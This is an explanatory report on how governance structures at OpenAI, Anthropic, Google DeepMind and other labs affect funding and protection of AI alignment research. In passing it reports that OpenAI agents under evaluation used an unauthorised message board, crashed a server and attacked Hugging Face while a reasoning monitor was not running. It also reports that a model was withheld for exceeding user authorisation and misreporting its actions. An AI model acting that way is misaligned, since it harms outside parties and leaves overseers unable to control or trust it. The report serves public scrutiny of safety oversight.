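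Alignment research at OpenAI continued after the Superalignment team ended, and some of the team's aims survived. In its statement on the dismissals, the company points to its publication *Monitoring Monitorability*, to tests it later released for outside researchers, and to a blog about alignment. Monitorability is the extent to which people can detect misbehaviour by watching a model, for example by reading its reasoning. The Superalignment plan included searching for bad behaviour and automating alignment research, and Pachocki still treats the automation as a priority.

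OpenAI kept publishing safety assessments after AGI Readiness ended and Candela left Preparedness, but not always when it released a product. In April 2025 it released a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks. A day earlier it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on a model's risks and tests that companies usually publish at launch. OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. But it had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its system card, which called the product a frontier model.

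Obsolete reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the framework updated but criticised the company for quietly dropping an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. In this case the team kept its name and continued its work, but the scope of that work narrowed, which a count of teams and staff would not have shown.

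Mission Alignment left little to trace, since a team that promoted the company's mission would not necessarily have produced papers. Two months after the news that the team had ended, OpenAI launched a fellowship that supports independent safety and alignment work by outside researchers, according to TNW's article on the July merger. The fellowship may add to OpenAI's alignment research, but it does not replace seven employees who could take part in internal decisions.

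OpenAI continued its system-card work after the changes of July and August 2026. Its *Safety* newsroom page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including an addendum to Astra's system card for the model GPT-6.1 Terra and a safety update for two other models. It also lists a post on detecting misalignment in frontier models and a revision of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Most of the other items concern products, access, misuse or user protection.

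These posts are good evidence that OpenAI's safety organisation still functions. They are weaker evidence about alignment research, because a new experiment can easily take longer than the three or four months since the merger. The newsroom list may also omit some posts from the alignment blog and so undercount the research.

System cards are a limited measure of progress. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, resigned in October 2026 and called its culture "broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he argues current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. If he is right, OpenAI could publish a thorough system card for every model and still make little progress on alignment.

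## What can OpenAI's board do for safety work now?

Mark Chen, an OpenAI executive, announced the merger of the company's safety teams into research, and its executives answer to a board. OpenAI has had two boards since October 2025. One has a committee that can stop a model's release, but it is much less clear whether the committee could protect a team's compute or prevent a merger of teams.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

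The arrangement came out of a long negotiation with Delaware and California. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither objected to the revised plan.

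The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a slightly smaller stake than Microsoft's but kept control of the company, OpenAI Group. Its special voting rights are attached to a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares.

Foundation directors who replaced the company's board would mostly be removing themselves. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor who sits only on the Foundation's. The two directors who had joined that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. One advantage of the overlap is that most Foundation directors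 hear about the business firsthand.

The two states gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, appears to meet that condition.

### What the attorneys general secured

Under the agreements, directors have a stricter duty on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. But this duty applies to directors, while Chen and Pachocki divide the research compute.

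The rule also leaves open what the mission of benefiting all of humanity requires. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a model useful to medical researchers this month serves humanity better than delaying it for more alignment work.

A mention of safety in the mission would make that argument harder, which is one reason critics noticed when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax return. The legal effect was probably small, because the mission that counts is the one in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum keeps that mission unchanged. Jennings describes it as including the safe development and distribution of the technology. Not For Private Gain, which has good reason to look for such a change, found no public update to the mission since the restructuring.

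The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation. It oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards or stop a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the terms.

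The reference to development matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased models in a test, so a committee that could act only at release could not have intervened. But outsiders cannot tell whether the approval right covers a decision to run such a test. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not published the contract, the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its interpretation of "safety and security". Under the memorandum, the approval right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but little about that practice is public either.

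OpenAI also agreed to keep the states informed. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also announce any material change to the committee's authority in advance. Senior people from the company meet Bonta's office every quarter, members of a Foundation committee are available twice a year, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None of these duties requires OpenAI to report that a safety team is losing its manager or its chips, though Bonta's staff could ask at a quarterly meeting.

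### Which powers reach compute and staff

Neither Delaware's published list of commitments nor the California memorandum mentions a safety budget, a share of compute or team structure. Some of the powers could still affect these indirectly.

| Power | Does it reach compute, staff or teams? |
|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Indirectly, because the directors choose the chief executive |
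| Make directors consider only the mission on safety | Only if directors decide on resources and treat the decision as a safety issue |
| Require safeguards before a release | Indirectly, because safeguards take compute and staff |
| Stop a release | It gives researchers more time, but no chips or staff |
| Approve the company's actions on safety and security | Possibly, depending on the unpublished contract |
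| Receive the information that the company's directors receive | It shows the division of compute only if executives show it to the directors |
| Obtain free services from the company | Yes, but for the Foundation's own work |
| Require notice to the attorneys general | No |

The power to require safeguards is probably the most useful of these to a safety team. If the committee will not accept a model until the company shows that the model stays within its authorised limits on unfamiliar tasks, executives have to give researchers the chips to work on the problem or forgo the launch. But this helps only with problems in the next model. A long-term programme like Superalignment would gain little, and might even lose compute if executives met the committee's demand by taking chips from longer-term alignment research.

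It is harder to say whether the committee could have blocked the merger of July 2026 or the changes to the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded. Either change could reasonably count as an action relating to safety, which would require the committee's approval, or as ordinary staffing, which would not. The Foundation could settle this by publishing the contract.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, have asked the committee to take the broader view. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the committee and two advisory bodies, they argue that how OpenAI handled their dismissal bears directly on safety oversight. They have a good point, since a committee cannot oversee safety practices properly if the people who see problems first are afraid to mention them. But even if the committee agrees, it may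 have no authority to reinstate anyone.

Only one clause plainly covers staff and technology, and it benefits the Foundation. It requires the company to supply, free of charge, whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, research and access to models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore ask for several full-time analysts to check what executives tell the committee. It could arguably also employ its own alignment researchers and demand models for them to study, and Chen could not cut that group at a planning meeting.

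The Foundation has shown no sign of wanting to do this. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in court in May 2026 that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, and called it a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff support the committee, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

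In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Tests had shown that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately tell them what it had done. The committee's power to stop a release exists for cases like this, so it matters who made the decision.

The public evidence suggests that management decided to hold back the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes only Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and does not mention the board's committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the company held the model back. It describes a process, overseen by the committee, in which staff may take such decisions to the Safety Advisory Group. The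 committee may therefore have been consulted, but this is not evidence that it ordered the company to stop the release.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Jackson is objecting that a private company decides such things without the government, and does not examine how the company divided the decision between its managers and directors.

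A decision by management does not prove that the committee is weak. Executives who expect the committee to reject a model have a good reason to withdraw it themselves, to avoid a formal defeat. OpenAI's executives also had other reasons that autumn. The Hugging Face attack had made the company's safety practices a public issue, and it had already paused some of its training. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the committee's power influenced the decision.

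Kolter gave better evidence of the committee's influence in May 2026, when he testified in the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for more information or data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and his claim is specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. He did not say publicly which models he meant or what the company changed during the delays.

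His testimony also partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If Weissman meant that the nonprofit had never tried, his case was weak, because its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. That attempt failed within five days, while the committee's delays apparently held. A delay is a much smaller demand than a new chief executive, and employees do not risk their shares over it, so the committee can probably enforce one without a revolt.

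### What the committee can find out

A strong committee is useful only if its members know when to act. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors receive, including any extra material on safety. These are good rights for an outside director, but they cover only what executives have chosen to give the board. The terms do not mention any right for the committee to search the company's records or question staff directly.

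The committee, if informed, could have asked for a halt at several points before the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these failures. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee its investigation.

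Even full cooperation from executives might not have been enough, because OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The system that monitors a model's reasoning had not run on those evaluations. Directors who depend on executives for information therefore depend indirectly on how much compute the executives give to monitoring. This is perhaps the best reason for the committee to take an interest in budgets, whether or not it can set them.

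California has since complained about access to information too. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. An OpenAI spokesperson disputes this in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), saying the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed reports on the incident.

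No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the regular meetings that Bonta negotiated in 2025 did not give him what he needed. The committee may not have the same trouble, because a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to withhold information from a prosecutor that do not apply to its own directors. The suit may affect resources more directly than the memorandum has. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, and such an order could require safeguards whatever the executives' priorities.

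### Paul Christiano's seat

A committee that receives limited information needs members who can tell what is missing. Christiano is well placed to do this because he used to work at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. If executives report good average results on a safety test, he is likely to ask how the model behaves on tasks unlike those in the test.

He is a full member of the Foundation's board and of the committee, but a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore take part in a decision to stop a model and listen when the company's directors discuss their budget, but he cannot vote on that budget.

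Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It lists no recusals for his work on the committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these figures are personal beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He worries most that AI systems could soon take over AI research, including improving themselves, so that capabilities advance much faster than alignment.

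He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". There is still little such evidence about the committee itself. The public knows of two formal delays, and only because a lawyer asked about them at the trial of a lawsuit Musk had brought for other reasons.

### Money for researchers outside the company

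The Foundation can also fund alignment research outside OpenAI, without going through the company's executives. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and supporting communities.

Alignment research is not one of the four areas. AI resilience, which OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba leads, is the most likely to include it, but Not For Private Gain's review of the grants gives no amount for alignment. Resilience would receive $250 million if the money were split equally, but alignment could receive far less than that, because resilience can also mean preparing society for the effects of AI.

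The $7.5 million for The Alignment Project came from the company, not the Foundation, and equals less than 1% of the Foundation's planned spending.

Not For Private Gain thinks the Foundation is moving too slowly. The Foundation plans to spend $1 billion, about 0.5% of the value of its stake, whereas the law would require an ordinary private foundation to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, since almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of one company that has not yet gone public, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The campaign's other worry, which is more relevant to alignment, is that the Foundation's grants may pay for things the company would otherwise have funded itself, freeing up the company's money without adding any research.

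Alignment researchers benefit from outside grants because OpenAI executives cannot cancel them to make room for a product launch. But researchers still need OpenAI's permission to study its unreleased models, unless the Foundation uses its right to free services to get them access.

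## Does Anthropic's structure protect alignment research?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outside trustees, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. The trustees have no reported authority over budgets or compute, so the trust could help alignment researchers only through the directors it chooses. Anthropic's founders control most other votes, and their wishes probably affect the researchers more than the trust does.

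### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei left his job as OpenAI's vice president of research at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Amodei has denied in interviews that they left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI. He has said that they disagreed about how to do it, and that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive.

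The founders are describing a competitor, so their account deserves some caution, but it fits what they did next. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a company they said would focus on safety and alignment. One of them, Christopher Olah, was known for studying what happens inside neural networks, work that may help researchers detect a misaligned model. So the people who set Anthropic's budgets had their own reasons to fund alignment research from the beginning.

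### How the trust elects directors

Anthropic created the trust two years later. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company changed its charter after a funding round to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock earns no money but lets the trust elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design. Under it, the trustees could choose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised certain amounts of money.

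The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), as of early October 2026 the trust had elected Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

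The empty seat weakened the trust because Anthropic's rules at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, he would have decided the matter. For more than four months, the trust therefore controlled a majority of the seats without having a majority of the votes. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

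The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July, so they lose nothing personally by approving a costly delay. But since they choose one another, it is unclear who would replace trustees who neglected the job.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was an Anthropic trustee until April 2024. The current trustees have other backgrounds. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, along with Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat is still empty. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the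 trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. People without a background in alignment research can still choose good directors, but they would need advice to judge whether an alignment team has too few chips, and the people best placed to give that advice work for Anthropic.

### Votes after the share offering

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public share offering on 26 October 2026 and announced that the sale had closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company divides the votes among five classes of stock (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

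| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

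The general matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders have votes, but they cannot win if the founders' company votes the other way. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further, complaining that they will have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. Each founder who is still a member of the founders' company has one vote within it, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

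This arrangement ends if most of the founders leave, after which the trust would be at its most powerful. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition begins once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that directors will from then on serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once.

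Until then, the founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on its nominating committee.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on this clause. If investors can abolish the trust whenever it gets in their way, it cannot protect anything from them. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether two or three large investors would be enough.

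Anthropic answered that the trust is an experiment and that an experiment needs a way to correct mistakes. The company also said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable defence of having such a clause, but it does not explain why the size of the supermajority had to be secret. Because it was secret, outsiders could not check whether the clause was a last resort or easy to use.

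Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as loops reads it, gives other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement. As of October 2026, neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trustees can appoint, was public.

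Under the prospectus, this power seems to have moved to people inside the company. thezvi reads it as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Google and Amazon, which have invested in Anthropic and supply it with compute, hold Class N shares that carry no general votes. This should reassure people who feared that large investors would remove the trustees to make Anthropic more profitable, though it is less reassuring for those who expected the trust to restrain the founders.

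Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. According to thezvi, the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The people with the most votes would then be those who have given up the most money. They might still want a high share price for the sake of the charities, but they have less to gain from it personally.

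The other common criticism is that the trust has hardly done anything. As far as is publicly known, it has mostly elected directors and trustees, sometimes slowly, and has never overruled Anthropic's management. Anthropic designed the trust for "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company, so long quiet periods are expected. But they don't show how the trustees would behave at such a juncture.

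Some investors have the opposite worry. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, on companies that give guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They found only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its owner in public. Fried and Reiter see a risk that such guardians will seriously damage a business. Both criticisms can be right, because trustees whose only strong power is to replace the board may go years without acting and then make a large change all at once.

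### Why the trust cannot allocate chips

If Anthropic's managers cut safety work from the reported 6% of research compute to 2%, the trustees would have to learn about the cut before they could respond. They receive advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Moving chips from one team to another is a routine decision that would probably not require notice.

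If the trustees did learn of a cut, they could object. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the trust as advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. The trust also contributes a closing commentary to the company's annual Public Benefit Report, and Anthropic (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as its first goal in that report. The trustees could use the commentary to criticize a cut publicly, if they were willing to embarrass the company.

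To force a change, they would have to go through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei under the powers in the prospectus, but can elect and remove the directors who could. The Wall Street Journal, in an article published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further, writing that the trust can stop company decisions. The two descriptions are compatible if the trust stops decisions through the directors it elects, as loops assumes. Managers know that replacing directors would be a drastic response to a disagreement over chips.

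The board's safety and risk committee may be more useful in practice. Its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, can presumably ask for compute figures before a cut causes serious problems. But Anthropic does not appear to have given the committee a budget to defend, and neither member has a background in alignment research.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tried to bind itself more directly through its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy borrowed the idea of laboratory biosafety levels. Models with more dangerous abilities fall under higher safety levels, which require stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, and to define level 4 before its models reached level 3.

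A pledge not to train the next model until certain safeguards exist could do more for alignment researchers than a sympathetic director, because it gives managers a strong reason to give chips to the people who can build those safeguards. Defining each level in advance makes the pledge harder to evade, because a company that sets the standard after finishing a model will be tempted to choose one the model already meets.

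Anthropic first weakened its promise to define safeguards in advance. By 2025 the policy named some abilities that would call for level 4 but left the details of level 4's safeguards to a future update. In May that year Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, so it had begun to use level 3 without fully defining level 4. Waiting has some merit, since safeguards written years ahead may turn out to be useless. But Anthropic knew when it made the promise that it would have to write them early.

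The larger change came with version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on plans for safety work and reports on risk that Anthropic publishes.

The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little except let less careful companies overtake it. By thezvi's account, Anthropic similarly says in the prospectus that it will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. This may well be the right strategy. But a promise to pause only when far ahead would seldom apply, because significant leads are rare in this industry. WGCU describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "neck-and-neck". The promise therefore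 gives managers little reason to fund safeguards early.

The policy is also a test of the trust, because under the 2025 version Anthropic's board was to consult the trustees before approving changes. There is no public record of the trustees objecting to version 3.0. They may have found the argument about competitors convincing, or they may have lacked the power to prevent the change. Whatever happened in private, the trust did not hold Anthropic to the most important promise the company had made about its own development.

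*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five forces that might make Anthropic delay a training run: its scaling policy, its customers, its compute suppliers, its public shareholders and the trust. The essay dismisses all but the trust. The scaling policy's history supports the essay on at least one point. Anthropic abandoned the policy's pledge while it was still a private company, so its leaders decided the pledge was too burdensome without pressure from the stock market.

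### Structure or people?

Anthropic seems to employ many safety researchers for its size, if Glass.ai's estimate of 119 is roughly right. One explanation is that Anthropic's legal form and its trust lead managers to fund this work. Another is that the founders care about it and hire people who feel the same way.

The order of events favours the second explanation. The founders built a company around safety in 2021, but the trust received its stock only in 2023 and could elect only a minority of directors for some time after that. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic when the trust was still far from controlling the board. An alignment researcher choosing an employer would probably look first at who works there and what the managers have funded before.

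Still, the structure may have helped with recruitment. A founder who gives up control over most board seats backs a promise with a sacrifice, and researchers who had watched OpenAI might find that more believable than a mission statement. Commercial incentives could also explain Anthropic's support for alignment research, regardless of governance or conviction, since some of that research pays for itself.

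The explanation based on people becomes weaker as the company grows. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, many of whom must have joined when it was already famous and its shares were very valuable. If a smaller proportion came for the safety work, the founders' preferences will matter even more, and so will what happens when the founders leave.

A change of chief executive could help separate these explanations, depending on who took over. If another founder succeeded Dario Amodei, the same seven people would probably still control 50.1% of the votes, and a steady safety budget would be weak evidence. Appointing someone from outside the company would be a better test. The directors would make that choice, so it would show what the trust's majority looks for in a chief executive. Observers could then compare safety's share of research compute before and after the change.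 If the share fell by half and the trustees did nothing, it would be hard to believe that the structure had been protecting it.

The test would be even better if only one or two founders remained. The Class F share would disappear after about a year and a half, and founders could no longer overrule the trust with the employees' help. But if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, employees could threaten to leave for another company, which is how OpenAI's staff defeated its board. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, and any of them could offer its staff jobs.

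### What the share offering changes

In the offering, Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total. Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If an alignment team at Anthropic is short of compute in the next year or two, the company will not be able to blame a lack of cash.

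However, Anthropic has also signed around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. That averages between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If customers' demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing it had agreed to buy. Chips would become available for research, but the company would be under pressure to cut other costs, including salaries.

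The founders' own shares now have a market price as well. At the end of September, each founder held between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They were already rich on paper, so this may not change their behaviour much. But they hold the most votes, and they can now see in the daily share price how investors react to a delay.

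Anthropic did warn those investors in its prospectus, which has more than 90 pages of risks, that its purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at shareholders' expense. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also admits that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to find, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that Anthropic was "acknowledging that capability could outpace safety". That risk gives Anthropic an obvious reason to put more into alignment research now.

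The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence that it will give up revenue for alignment research. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. But if a future chief executive does give up revenue to make time for alignment research, the warnings will make it harder for shareholders to claim they weren't told this could happen.

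## How do safety teams fare at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation. Their managers can enlarge, merge or close a safety team without consulting a group set up to protect its work. Even so, Google DeepMind has had an alignment team since 2016. Meta and Microsoft each broke up a responsible AI team in 2023, and xAI reportedly had hardly any safety staff.

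### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a public company, but Google cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the shareholder votes.

DeepMind's leaders tried to negotiate more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

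DeepMind's leaders had little leverage when they asked Alphabet, their only funder, to give up control of the lab and presumably to keep funding it. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, could defeat their board in 2023 because Microsoft offered them jobs and chips.

DeepMind now has two internal councils. Shane Legg, a cofounder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Two executives chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

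These councils may give good advice, but the company can change the principles they apply. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

### A small team with enough chips

DeepMind's main alignment group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads. In August 2024, members wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and another 37% so far that year, so it had nearly doubled in about 20 months. When a reader asked for the team's size, one member replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. This range excludes people who work on the safety of current products.

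If the team had 40 members in August 2024, that growth amounted to only about 11 people that year. Later figures are missing, but Shah told 80,000 Hours, in an interview that Wiblin dates to December 2025, that his team was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. A DeepMind spokeswoman told the Bloomberg columnist whose article Mint carried that an extensive team contributed to safety across the company, but gave no number.

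Shah's account of compute differs sharply from what Kahn's sources said about the Superalignment team. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, from February 2025, he wrote that a lack of compute wasn't holding back any of his team's projects. He guessed that increasing staff by up to 25% would do about ten times as much good as increasing compute by the same percentage.

This was a recruitment post, so he had a reason to sound positive. But new colleagues would soon have noticed if his account were false, and Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, wrote that the earlier answers mostly still held. A team can also have enough chips because it has few people to use them. Managers also control the number of jobs, so a shortage of people may be their decision, though it may only mean that good candidates are scarce.

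Shah said the team's role is advisory and that if Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision counts. Shah takes a concern to his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against a launch if she agrees with him. He thinks a veto would be the wrong goal, because pursuing one means assuming that safety staff and the rest of the company are adversaries. When his team needs more time for evaluations, it can push back, though by "not an infinite amount".

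Dragan began as head of safety and now also helps lead post-training for Gemini, Google's main model. The second role gives her more influence over how Google trains Gemini, but it also creates the conflict of interest that critics see in OpenAI's merger of safety and research.

Shah described another constraint, which more compute for experiments would not remove. Google has to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and following instructions. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at something else, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Researchers may therefore have to wait to put their results into Gemini.

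### Why Google kept the team

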